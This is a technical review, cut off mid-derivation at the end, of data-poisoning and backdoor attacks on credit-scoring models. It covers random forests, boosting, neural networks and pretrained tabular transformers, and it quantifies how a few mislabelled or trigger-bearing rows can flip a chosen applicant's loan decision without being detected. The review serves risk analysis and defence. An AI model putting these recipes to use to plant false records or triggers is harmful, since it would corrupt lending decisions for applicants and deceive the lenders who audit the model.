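The same random forest can rank first or last depending on whether the researcher measures average accuracy or the effect on one targeted applicant. In a fully grown forest, each tree's vote on an applicant comes from roughly one similar training record. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, about 5% of the trees give the wrong vote, which rarely changes the majority. But an attacker who targets one applicant can control 63% of the trees' votes with a single mislabeled copy of that applicant's record.

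Random label flips also make safe borrowers look riskier, which matters even at low flip rates and does not show up in accuracy. With 5% of all labels wrong, a group with a 5% chance of default appears to have a rate of 9.5%, and its score falls from 685 to 665. Neither averaging more trees nor boosting can correct this, because the error is in the default rate that both methods are fitted to estimate. The same bias rarely changes an image classifier's output, because the classifier only has to pick the most likely class.

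A model's settings can matter more than whether it is a random forest or a boosted model. "Random forest" covers both Alparslan's fully grown trees, where a leaf holds one record, and the five-level trees of Paladini and colleagues. A boosted model with 100 records per leaf also differs greatly from one that can isolate a dozen. A lender can therefore learn little about its own model from a comparison at default settings, especially if its model uses minimum leaf sizes or monotonic constraints.

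Of these experiments, only the one-copy test gives results for loan outcomes at small poisoning rates. The nearest other evidence is Maurino's test on the Kaggle credit risk table, where 30% wrong labels reduced the forest's F1 by 17% and logistic regression's by 30%. That agrees with the image results, but the poisoning rate is much higher than in a small attack. *Robust-GBDT* (2023) compares forests, AdaBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM on 25 general datasets, but it tests nothing between clean labels and 10% flipped, the range in which an attacker is most likely to go unnoticed.

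## Neural networks and pretrained tabular models

A decision tree can isolate a false record with a few splits. A neural network needs many small weight adjustments to do the same, so the harm from a false record depends partly on how long training lasts. Pretrained tabular models skip this training. Their weights are fixed, and they use the lender's labelled records as input for each prediction, so a false record can affect predictions immediately.

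### How a network fits a few false records

As before, *y* is 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted", and *r* is the model's current estimate of the chance of repayment. In one training step, a single record changes an applicant's log-odds by about

change in log-odds ≈ (η/*n*) × (*y* − *r*) × similarity

where η is the learning rate and *n* is the number of training records. The similarity measures how strongly the same weights affect the output for both the record and the applicant. In logistic regression, the features alone determine it. In a network it also depends on the hidden layers, and these change during training. The network can therefore learn to separate a false record from the honest ones around it.

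Suppose the false records all have incomes between 3,000 and 3,200. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Three such units, with thresholds at 3,000, 3,100 and 3,200 and output weights of 1, −2 and 1, raise the score between 3,000 and 3,200 and leave it unchanged elsewhere. A scorecard whose bins must each hold 5% of the records usually can't change the score for such a narrow range alone. A second hidden layer can combine several such conditions, so a deeper network needs fewer units to single out a rare combination of income, job length and loan purpose.

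Early stopping means ending training when the error on a validation set stops falling. It helps because networks usually learn common patterns first. In a simplified model of training, the error on a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−*cmt*), where *m* is the number of records that share the pattern, *t* is the number of steps and *c* is a constant. By the time the network has removed 99% of the error on a pattern shared by 1,000 records, it has removed only 4.5% of the error on one shared by ten. Popular training methods such as Adam narrow this gap because they rescale the steps for each weight. Early stopping does nothing against poison that alters a common pattern. If an attacker relabels 15% of all defaulters, the network learns the false default rate as quickly as it would have learned the true one.

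Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, so a weight stays large only if enough records keep pushing it up. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 for *m* planted "repaid" records, and for applicants like them, and 0 for everyone else. Its output weight *w* settles where the two forces balance:

(*m*/*n*) × (1 − *r*) = λ*w*

In a table of 100,000 records, with a weight-decay strength λ of 0.0001, ten planted records add 7 points to the scores of applicants whose risk of default would otherwise be 30%, and 100 planted records add 34. Without weight decay, the scores would keep rising for as long as training continued.

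### Few results for trained networks

Published tests of label poisoning on trained tabular networks are scarce. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) covers label-flipping work that includes image classification and spam filtering. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tried their chosen flips on multi-layer networks, but on images. Maurino's network on the Kaggle credit risk table lost more than a quarter of its F1 score, but 30% of the labels were wrong.

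The most useful recent figures come from a control experiment in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). It compared neural networks with two hidden layers to a tuned XGBoost model on 24 small tables, none of them about credit. One attack relabelled the 15% of training records that lay closest to the others. The networks' average accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points from 85.0%, and XGBoost's by 4.8 points from 86.3%.

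A second attack used far fewer false records. For each class, it added wrongly labelled records at the class's centre, numbering 1% of the training table, with a minimum of three. With two classes and a large enough table, the poisoning rate is about 2%. The network lost 0.7 points and XGBoost lost 0.4, and neither loss was clearly distinguishable from zero.

All the networks used early stopping and weight decay and had the same depth, so the results don't show how much early stopping or weight decay helped, or whether depth matters. The results are also average accuracies, so they can't show whether a few false labels could change the decision for one chosen applicant.

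### Models that read the records at prediction time

TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known pretrained tabular models. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain how the second version of TabPFN works:

1. The developers generate about 130 million artificial tables, each from its own random set of cause-and-effect rules.
2. They hide some of the labels in each table and train a network to predict them from the remaining rows.
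3. They fix the network's weights and release it. A user supplies a table of labelled rows, called the context, along with a new row, and the network returns a probability for the new row's label.

The network is a transformer, so it can use information from other rows when it processes each row. Numbers called attention weights determine how much each of the other rows contributes.

Zhang and colleagues describe the output as an approximation to a Bayesian average. If *D* is the context, *x* the new applicant and π a possible rule linking features to outcomes, the ideal answer is

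*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ π(*y* | *x*) *p*(π | *D*) dπ

The model averages the predictions of all candidate rules, giving more weight to those that fit the context well. A false row in the context makes some wrong rules fit better.

Since the context takes the place of training data, the poisoning rate is the share of context rows that are poisoned. Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which the lender assembles once and reuses, from a live one, which the model reads from a working database. With a frozen context, the attacker has to insert the false row before the lender assembles it, much as they would have to poison a trained model's data before training. With a live context, the row affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. Nobody could then reproduce the prediction or find its cause unless the lender keeps a copy of the context used for each decision.

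This speed mainly helps insiders. An outsider must still wait for a loan's outcome, but an employee who can write to the table could add a "repaid" record while an application is pending.

### One wrong copy of the applicant

Alparslan tested the simplest version of this attack on TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, using 30 public tables with two classes and only numerical features. One of them is a credit table. The tables were chosen so that both models had an AUC of at least 0.8 on each.

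Alparslan cut each table to at most 3,000 rows and split it into five parts. Each part served once as the test set, with the other four forming a context of up to 2,400 rows. From each test part, Alparslan chose up to five targets per class, for a total of 1,480. The attack replaced one to five random context rows with mislabeled but otherwise exact copies of the target. One copy in 2,400 rows is a poisoning rate of 0.04%, and five copies made up at most 1.2% of the smallest context.

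For comparison, Alparslan trained a random forest, a CatBoost model and a logistic regression with default settings on the same poisoned rows. The table shows each model's average attack success rate on the targets it had classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
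| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

A control experiment used the same copies with the correct label. These flipped only one target across all five models and every number of copies. A single correct copy also fixed 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's. The flips were therefore caused by the wrong label rather than the mere presence of a copy.

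Predictions for other people hardly changed. For both pretrained models, the AUC on the remaining test rows moved by at most 0.001 on average, and by about 0.010 on the worst-affected table. A lender that monitored only AUC would almost certainly miss the attack.

The forest's result follows from its fully grown trees, most of which contain the false copy. CatBoost adds together 1,000 six-level trees, and stronger regularisation might have protected it better. On average, one copy succeeds against CatBoost almost as often as against TabICL, but on different tables. On phoneme, a table of vowel sounds, one copy flipped 98% of targets in both pretrained models and 23% in CatBoost. On wilt, a table about diseased trees, it flipped 73% in CatBoost and at most 2% in the others.

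Logistic regression is resistant because one record in 2,400 barely changes its weights. The median change in probability was 0.003. It is still vulnerable when one class is very small. In a table of card payments with only four real frauds in the context, five false copies flipped 56% of the targets. Logistic regression also ranked test rows less well before the attack, with an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

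### Why the prediction flips

TabICL turns each row into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. A small network then reads the target's embedding and chooses a class. Alparslan averaged the embeddings of the context rows in each class and checked which average the target pointed towards:

*m* = cos(target, wrong-class average) / cos(target, true-class average)

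The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and smaller when they diverge. If *m* is above 1, the target is closer in direction to the wrong class.

Among targets that flipped after one copy, *m* rose from 0.82 to 1.05. The target's embedding turned by roughly 39 degrees, while the class averages turned by less than 4. The false copy therefore mainly changes where TabICL places the target, with little effect on how it represents a typical member of each class. The number of the target's 25 nearest genuine rows that carried the wrong label rose from about 1 before the attack to about 21 afterwards. *m* is only an approximate measure, since it was still below 1 for about a quarter of the flipped targets.

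TabPFN classifies by a weighted vote. It gives each context row a weight, the weights sum to 1, and the probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label. A target's prediction flips when rows with the wrong label receive more than half the total weight.

When a single false copy flipped a target's prediction, it received an average of 31% of the weight in the vote. Genuine rows with the wrong label supplied another 45%, up from 11% before the attack, because the copy had made the model treat them as more relevant. Three copies together received 72%, which was usually enough to decide the vote without those rows.

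Alparslan measured these changes without intervening in the models, so the measurements alone don't prove what causes a flip. Biloš and colleagues intervened in an older version of TabPFN by making its attention uniform at the layer where the vote forms. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what the model would get by always guessing the most common class. They also found that predicting the class with the nearest average came within about one percentage point of TabICLv2's accuracy. Both results support Alparslan's account of the two models.

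Alparslan concludes that the models reason soundly from forged evidence, because predictions follow the copy's label, more copies have more effect, and a genuine duplicate with the true label can protect the target. No single false copy flipped a target that had such a duplicate. These results show that the models respond sensibly to evidence, but a crude rule that copies the label of the closest rows would behave in much the same way. Whether one row should have so much influence depends on how predictable the outcomes are, and lending outcomes are not very predictable.

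### Many wrong labels at once

Pretrained models look much more robust when the false labels are scattered at random. In a test with two informative features, *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) flipped up to 35% of the labels at random and found no fall in TabPFN's AUC. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduced the model of the same name, replaced up to half of the labels in six tables with random ones, and the model's performance tended to fall less than that of tree-based models.

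Random label errors make safe borrowers look riskier even when the model's ranking of borrowers barely changes, so a stable AUC is only partly reassuring to a lender. With 35% of labels wrong, an applicant with a 5% risk of default appears to have a 36.5% risk, and their score falls from 685 to 616.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* covers lower poisoning rates, using contexts of 2,000 rows of computer-network traffic, half of it malicious. The attack relabelled malicious rows as harmless. At the 5% setting, TabPFN-2.5 was still 99.9% accurate and TabICL 99.1%. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 fell only to 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2% and varied widely between runs. The XGBoost model in this experiment learned from clean labels, so it can't serve as a comparison. In another test, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling up to 20% of the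 context with rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy.

Biloš and colleagues also ran the attack on central records against pretrained models. At a poisoning rate of 15%, three times the upper limit for a small attack, TabPFN's average accuracy over 49 tables fell from 0.854 to 0.828, while XGBoost's fell from 0.828 to 0.782. The tables include German Credit, where the attack relabels 120 of 800 context rows. On 16 tables with categorical features, again including German Credit, TabPFN lost 2.4 points and TabICL lost 2.8.

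Biloš and colleagues expected this attack to hurt pretrained models especially, because it corrupts rows that other rows rely on. They see support for this in the 24-table comparison, where TabPFN lost 3.9 points and TabICL 3.3, compared with 2.8 for the trained network. But the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and XGBoost, which has no attention weights, lost the most. The experiment provides stronger evidence that TabPFN tolerates many wrong labels than that it is especially vulnerable to them.

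It also doesn't conflict with Alparslan's result, since changing one person's prediction barely moves average accuracy.

### How much of this applies to lending

The credit table in Alparslan's study has 16,714 borrowers, ten features and equal numbers in each class. It is probably a balanced extract from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Both pretrained models had their lowest AUC on this table, about 0.84.

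| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 3% | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| TabPFN | 15% | 39% | 73% | 100% |
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 20% | 62% | 85% | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Each figure rests on 37 to 43 targets, so 3% is a single person. Even so, one copy was clearly much weaker here than on the average table against both pretrained models and CatBoost. Correct copies were also weaker, with one fixing only 20% of TabICL's mistakes and 11% of TabPFN's. This is probably because borrowers with similar features often have different outcomes, so one more outcome does little to help predict the next applicant's.

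A low AUC doesn't guarantee this protection. On the jannis table, TabICL's AUC was 0.853, almost as low as on the credit table, but one copy flipped 72% of its targets and all of TabPFN's. The AUC may be low on jannis because the pattern is too complicated to learn from 2,400 rows, in which case an exact copy would be very informative. Even on the credit table the protection is slight, since an attacker needs only two more rows.

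The approval cutoff matters more. Alparslan counts a prediction as flipped when its probability crosses 50%, but a lender with a credit-score cutoff of 680 accepts a default risk of at most 5.9%. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk from ten similar borrowers and counts each poisoned copy of the applicant as another borrower. One copy labeled "defaulted" would raise the risk from 5% to 14%, enough for a refusal. Lowering a 60% risk below 5.9% would take 92 copies labeled "repaid".

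Real models give exact copies more weight than this. On the credit table, when three copies flipped a target's prediction, TabPFN still gave the true label an average of 19% of its vote. For a defaulter, that would mean an estimated default risk of 19% and a score of 641, still too low for a loan. The table's artificial 50% default rate inflates the risk estimates, so the score could be closer to the approval cutoff on an ordinary loan table.

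A large loan table may also dilute the attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither TabPFNv2 nor the first TabICL could use more than 10,000 context rows in practice. Newer versions accept larger tables. If a lender drew 10,000 rows at random from the 105,000 training rows of Give Me Some Credit, each false copy would have a 9.5% chance of selection, and the attacker would need about 32 copies to get three into the context on average. Some systems instead retrieve the rows most similar to each applicant, so an exact copy of the applicant's row is certain to be included, however large the table is.

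Djilani and colleagues tested pretrained models on loan data, but only against evasion attacks, which alter the application being scored and leave the labelled examples in the model's context clean. Their attack reduced accuracy on the targeted class to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. Small changes to an application can therefore alter these models' predictions, but the researchers didn't test the effect of false records in the context.

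The results for trained trees with default settings probably overstate the danger, because a larger minimum leaf size would greatly reduce the effect of one copy.

The attacker must also know the applicant's exact row, including bureau data that the applicant may not know. Alparslan tested only exact copies, so the study doesn't show how quickly the effect fades when the two rows differ. They could differ if, for example, the bureau updated a card balance after the attacker made the copy.

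## Reliance on a few dominant features

A credit model can use dozens of features but rely mostly on one, such as a bureau score. This reliance clearly helps an attacker who can corrupt that feature's values. For an attacker who can only change some borrowers' labels, the feature's importance matters less than the number of clean records from which the model learns its effect. No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of poisoning on credit models that rely on a few features to different degrees, so most of the argument rests on calculation.

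### Measuring concentration

A feature is dominant if it accounts for a large share of a model's predictions under a stated importance measure. A feature is shallow if it has a simple, superficial correlation with default that is easy to imitate, although the term has no settled definition. A bureau score can dominate a model without being shallow, because a good score takes years of repayments to build. Stated income is much easier to fake, but it has little effect on applicants' scores in Poretschkin's scorecards.

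To calculate SHAP values, the researcher starts from the model's average prediction, adds an applicant's feature values one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction, then averages these steps over many different orders. A feature's mean absolute SHAP value is its importance, which leads to two simple measures:

share of a feature = its importance / total importance of all features

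concentration = Σ share²

Concentration ranges from 1/*k*, when all *k* features matter equally, to 1, when only one matters. Its inverse is easier to picture because it gives the equivalent number of equally important features. For example, a concentration of 0.25 is equivalent to four equally important features.

Permutation importance is an alternative to SHAP. The researcher shuffles one feature's values among the test applicants and measures how far AUC falls. This can understate the importance of two features that carry the same information, because a model that uses both still has one when the other is shuffled.

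### Which features dominate credit models

Bureau scores and past delinquency rank highest in most published rankings of feature importance. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP*, found that an external credit score dominated predictions on data from the lender Home Credit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same for XGBoost, LightGBM and a random forest, with the ratio of the loan to the price of the goods ranked second. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), the number of delinquent credit lines ranked first in all five models. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), the FICO score, a widely used US bureau score, ranked first in logistic regression and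 XGBoost, and debt relative to income ranked between third and fifth in the study's three models.

A ranking doesn't show how far the first feature is ahead of the second. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) gives SHAP figures for a random forest trained on 4,269 loan applications from Kaggle. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) gives them for a LightGBM model of about 396,000 Lending Club loans. The table uses these figures and, for Poretschkin's scorecard, the gap in points between each feature's best and worst bins.

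| Model | Top feature | Its share | Concentration | Equivalent number of equal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Kaggle loan approvals | Credit score | 79% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Scorecard, Give Me Some Credit | Share of credit lines in use | 30% | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| LightGBM, Lending Club (ten listed features) | Sub-grade | 26% | 0.13 | 7.5 |

The Kaggle model is an extreme case. When Keshtmand and colleagues searched for small changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, 76% of the solutions changed the credit score and only 20% changed the loan's term, the next most frequent feature changed. But this forest predicts whether the lender approved the loan, with 98% accuracy. It may mostly have learned an approval rule based on the score, and would then be weak evidence of how far one feature can dominate a model that predicts default.

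The other two models are more concentrated than they look, because several of their features measure much the same thing. Lending Club's sub-grade, grade and interest rate all reflect the platform's own assessment of the borrower, and together they make up 41% of the listed importance. In the scorecard, the three counts of past late payments span 105 of the 184 points. Treating these counts as one feature raises the scorecard's concentration from 0.21 to 0.42, the same as if it had 2.4 equally important features.

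A feature's range of points also overstates its influence when few borrowers fall into one of its bins. Poretschkin's weights of evidence imply that only 5.6% of borrowers had ever been 90 days late, so the feature recording this moves the average borrower's score by about 4 points, even though its range is 42 points.

How a developer encodes features can change which one ranks first. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of default on the Taiwan Credit table, and the credit limit ranked first in 96 of them. *AICO* (2025), using the same table, identifies past delinquencies as strong predictors, with recent ones mattering most. The first study gave each combination of month and length of delay its own column, which divides the importance of repayment history among dozens of columns, while the credit limit has only one. Adding up the importance scores of related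 columns before ranking them would avoid this.

### Why concentration could make a model fragile

In a hypothetical example, two logistic regressions use features that all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One model gives a weight of 2.0 to a single feature, while the other gives 0.5 to each of four correlated features. Both models add 2.0 to the log-odds of repayment for an applicant who is one standard deviation above the mean on every feature.

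Now suppose poisoning cuts one weight by 40%. The applicant's log-odds fall by 0.8 (23 points) in the first model and by 0.2 (6 points) in the second. A score of 690 would drop to 667 in the first model and 684 in the second. With a cutoff of 680, the lender would refuse the loan only if it used the first model.

This argument is strongest when the attacker controls the source of a feature. A corrupt credit bureau, for example, could alter its score for every borrower in a lender's table. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, point out that such an attacker can partly alter up to 100% of the training records, whereas most guarantees against poisoned records apply only when about 1% or less of the records are poisoned.

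One defence trains several submodels on separate sets of features and combines their predictions by vote. One corrupted feature can change only one vote, which reduces the winning label's lead by at most two, so a lead of five votes survives the corruption of any two features. Half of the predictions on a weather dataset withstood at least four corrupted features, and half of those on a house-price dataset withstood at least three. The main guarantee assumes that the labels have not been corrupted. The defence would also be hard to apply to a model that relies on a few features as heavily as the Kaggle model does, since only one submodel would use the credit score and the others would probably predict poorly.

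The amount of false data needed to cut a feature's weight by 40% depends on the kind of error. In a linear regression with one feature, replacing 5% of the feature's values with random values from the same column lowers its weight by about 5%. If the errors were ten standard deviations in random directions, corrupting 0.7% of the records would be enough for a 40% cut. A scorecard prevents such large errors by putting any extreme value into an end bin. These differences may partly explain why corrupting one feature harmed some of Maurino's models but not others.

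### What happens when the lender refits the model

The coefficient example assumes that the other weights stay the same, but a lender fits all the weights together. Suppose the four features have pairwise correlations of 0.8, and the poisoned records are unusual only in the first feature. The influence formula for logistic regression gives a rough estimate if the Hessian is proportional to these correlations. As the first weight falls by 0.2, each of the others rises by about 0.06, because those features can replace most of the first one's contribution to the score. An applicant who is high on all four then loses only 0.015, less than half a point.

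The attacker may also corrupt all four features. The table compares attacks whose records are equally unusual in each feature they affect. The attacks are scaled so that the single weight of 2.0 falls by 0.1. "High" means one standard deviation above the mean, and the applicant in the last column is average on the other three features.

| Model and poison | Loss for an applicant high on all four | Loss for an applicant high on the first only |
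|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Four features, poison unusual in the first only | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Four features, poison unusual in all four | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Spreading the weight across features protects typical applicants against errors in one feature but makes the individual weights less stable. An applicant whose features disagree, such as someone with a high bureau score and an otherwise average record, can lose almost four times as much as in the one-feature model.

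Spreading the model's reliance across four features does not protect typical applicants from poisoned data that affects all four. An attacker who relabels real borrowers produces this kind of poison without trying, because most people who are far above the mean on one of these features are also above it on the others.

Correlated features can also make an importance chart misleading before any attack. In the LightGBM model of AlMarri and colleagues, a higher interest rate *raised* the predicted chance of repayment, probably because sub-grade already carries most of the information about risk and the interest rate only adjusts sub-grade's contribution. A lender who saw this pattern after an attack might wrongly attribute it to the poisoned data.

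### The number of records behind a feature

A feature usually becomes dominant because thousands of records show the same relationship between it and default, so an attacker who changes labels has to outweigh those records. In the Give Me Some Credit training data, about 5,900 borrowers had previously been 90 or more days late, and about 2,460 of them defaulted. In a scorecard that uses only this feature, an attacker would have to change about 1,300 of those labels from "defaulted" to "repaid" to reduce the gap in log-odds between these borrowers and everyone else by 40%. That is a small attack, at 1.2% of the training records, but it removes more than half of the group's recorded defaults.

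If a rare category, such as an unusual loan purpose, has 50 borrowers and the same default rate, 11 flips (0.01% of the training records) would raise its score by the same 31 points. The attacker relabels 22% of the group in both cases, so the number of flips needed depends on the size of the group and not on the feature's importance. Scorecards limit this weakness by merging small categories until each bin holds 5% of the records, as in the example of 50 flips in one bin. A model that gives every rare category its own weight lacks this protection.

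The first attack raises the scores of everyone with a serious late payment, which would suit an attacker with no specific target. The second affects very few people, which is an advantage for an attacker who wants one particular loan approved.

Research on other data also suggests that a strong feature can be hard to poison. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) found that linear models trained on image data resist untargeted poisoning better when the features separate the classes well. Ordinary instability among the 100 Taiwan models also affected the strongest feature less. The credit limit never ranked lower than second, while an indicator of repayment status in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. An attacker would probably find it easier to reorder features in the middle of the list than at the top.

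A single record can also have too much influence on a model that spreads its predictions over many features. In *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, Ma and Sun (2026) distinguish the change in a prediction when one feature is missing from the change when one record is missing. They prove that choosing random subsets of features, as a random forest does at each split, can make predictions less sensitive to a missing feature. But in Alparslan's experiments, one mislabelled copy of an applicant's record almost always changed a random forest's decision and hardly ever changed a logistic regression's.

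### How penalties and feature selection change the weights

Developers influence concentration when they choose a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. An infinity-norm penalty counts only the largest absolute weight. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a model spreads its weights:

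evenness = sum of absolute weights / (number of weights × largest absolute weight)

For the two models in the coefficient example, with three unused features added to the first, this gives:

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Infinity-norm penalty | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the four features are nearly identical, both sets of weights fit the data about equally well. L2 then strongly favours the even weights, and the infinity norm also favours them. L1 penalises both sets equally, so small differences in the training records determine which features keep their weight and which drop to zero. A few poisoned records can create such a difference.

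In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, Demontis, Russu and colleagues found that the infinity norm gave the most secure classifier when attackers could change only a few features. But they tested evasion attacks against classifiers trained on clean data.

A related defence against label flips evens out the weights of training records rather than features. In *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017) apply the penalty to these weights so that no single record (a file in their case, a borrower in credit scoring) counts for too much. In a small artificial example with 18 of 60 labels (30%) flipped, the test error was 15% with this method and 60% with a standard support vector machine. This result is not evidence that evenly weighted features resist label flips.

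Stepwise selection tends to produce a model that relies on a few features. It adds the most useful feature, then the one that helps most given the first, and stops when the gain becomes too small. Once one of several correlated features is in the model, adding the others improves it little. Selection for Poretschkin's automated scorecard stopped when the next feature improved average precision, a measure of how well the model picks out defaulters, by less than 0.002. It also removed features whose values the rest could predict almost completely. The automated scorecard shared five of its six features with the manual one. The last feature selected was debt payments relative to income, where the manual scorecard used the number of property loans.

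Poison can push a useless feature over such a margin. The manual scorecard admits features with an information value of at least 0.02, which sums, over the feature's bins,

(share of repayers − share of defaulters) × weight of evidence

Suppose a feature is unrelated to default and divides the training records into two bins, one of which holds 5% of them. Its information value is zero. Relabelling 180 of the 351 defaulters in the small bin as non-defaulters, which changes 0.17% of all training records, raises the information value just above 0.02. The scorecard now includes the feature and gives applicants in that bin more points. A reviewer might still reject the feature if there is no plausible reason for the pattern.

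### Poisoning the choice of features

*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) tested attacks on three linear methods: LASSO (L1 penalty), ridge regression (L2 penalty) and the elastic net (both penalties). The task was to recognise malicious PDF files from how often 114 keywords appeared in them. Each model learned from 300 files, and the results are averages over five random splits with 5,000 test files each.

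The attacker added up to 75 files, for a poisoning rate of up to 20%, and used the two-level method to adjust the files' keyword counts. At the 20% poisoning rate, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to about 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage. Poison designed on a separate sample of 300 files worked about as well as poison designed on the real training data.

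To see whether the models still relied on the same keywords, Xiao and colleagues compared the *k* features with the largest weights before and after the attack. If *r* of them appear in both lists and there are *d* features in all,

stability = (*r* × *d* − *k*²) / (*k* × (*d* − *k*))

A stability of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they overlap no more than random lists would. Two random lists of 30 keywords drawn from 114 share about eight. At poisoning rates below 5% (at most 15 added files), the stability of LASSO's list fell almost to zero. Ridge regression's list remained more stable.

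Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression was more robust partly because it spreads weight more evenly, which reduces the effect of each training record on the ranking. Of the published results, this comes closest to testing the concentration claim. But LASSO and ridge regression differ in more than concentration, and the gap in their error rates was small even at 20% poisoning. The PDF experiment also had about one feature for every three training records, a far higher ratio than in Give Me Some Credit, where 15 false records could not disrupt the ranking in the same way. A lender that chooses among hundreds of candidate features using a few thousand loans would be closer to the PDF experiment.

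*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studied an attacker who wants a particular kind of feature to be selected. An attacker who could see the training data found the most unstable feature and planted records that correlated it as strongly as possible with the outcome. This took fewer records than an attack designed without seeing the data. The tests included medical tables in which each feature is a gene. In these tables, some irrelevant features look almost useful by chance, and these features differ from sample to sample. A substitute sample therefore helps an attacker with this goal less than it helped one who only wanted to increase the error rate. At a bank, an insider who can read the training table would have the advantage.

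### An experiment that would test the claim

Dropping the top feature and repeating the attack is the obvious test, but on its own it could easily mislead. Without credit use, the late-payment counts in Poretschkin's scorecard would span 81% of the remaining points instead of 57%. If they count as one feature, concentration rises from 0.42 to 0.68, assuming that the other weights don't change. The model would also lose accuracy, which could itself change how it responds to poison. A better experiment on Give Me Some Credit would compare five versions of the model:

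1. The full model.
2. A model without credit use.
3. A model without the least important feature, as a control for having one feature fewer.
4. A model with a cap on the weight of credit use.
5. A model that replaces credit use with four noisy versions whose average is the original value, fitted with an L2 penalty.

The fifth version isolates concentration best, because it spreads the weight over four features without removing any information. The researcher would recalculate the concentration of each version, adding up related features, and check how much the model really depends on each one. In *UTOPIA* (2026), which hides misleading shortcuts in tables to stop others from learning from them, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the most important features and barely changed when they removed the least important. Ma and Sun's feature instability gives a more detailed measure:

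feature instability = (1/*d*) × Σ (prediction with all features − prediction without feature *j*)²

where the sum runs over all *d* features and the researcher refits the model each time.

The researcher would then run the same three attacks on each version, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The first attack flips the labels of randomly chosen defaulters, the second flips the most influential labels for a chosen group of applicants, and the third corrupts the values of a single feature. The researcher would have to redesign the poisoned data for each version. Otherwise, a model without the credit-use feature would look robust only because the attack targeted a feature it no longer had.

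For each version, the researcher would count the decisions that flip compared with those of its own clean model, keeping the approval rate the same and subtracting the flips caused by replacing genuine records with other genuine records. If concentration makes models fragile in general, the fifth version should have fewer flips than the first under all three attacks. The calculations above suggest a narrower result, with a clear benefit when the attacker corrupts one feature and little or none when the attacker changes labels. Repeating the experiment with boosted trees would show whether this holds beyond linear models. Including a dataset with a bureau score would also help, since attackers may choose important features for triggers too. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) used such triggers on network traffic and reached a 95% attack success rate with 1% of the training data poisoned.

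## Planted triggers in loan and other tabular data

To plant a trigger, an attacker picks a feature value, or a combination of values, that almost no honest borrower has. The model then learns what the trigger means almost entirely from the poisoned rows, so the attacker doesn't have to outweigh thousands of honest records, as they would to change how the model treats a dominant feature.

### From the poisoned rows to a later application

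A backdoor attack on a lender would have four steps:

1. The attacker gives some training rows the trigger and the label "repaid".
2. The lender trains its model as usual. Every row with the trigger repaid, so the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a safe borrower.
3. The lender tests the model on ordinary applicants. None of them has the trigger, and the results look normal.
4. Later, a risky applicant applies with the trigger, and the model approves the loan.

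Suppose 525 of the 105,000 training rows in Give Me Some Credit (0.5%) carry the trigger, and their other features suggest a 30% risk of default, which means a score of 624. A logistic regression gives the trigger a weight *w* of its own, with an L2 penalty of strength 0.0001. If the other weights don't change, *w* grows until the penalty balances the pull of the planted rows:

0.005 × (1 − *r*) = 0.0001 × *w*

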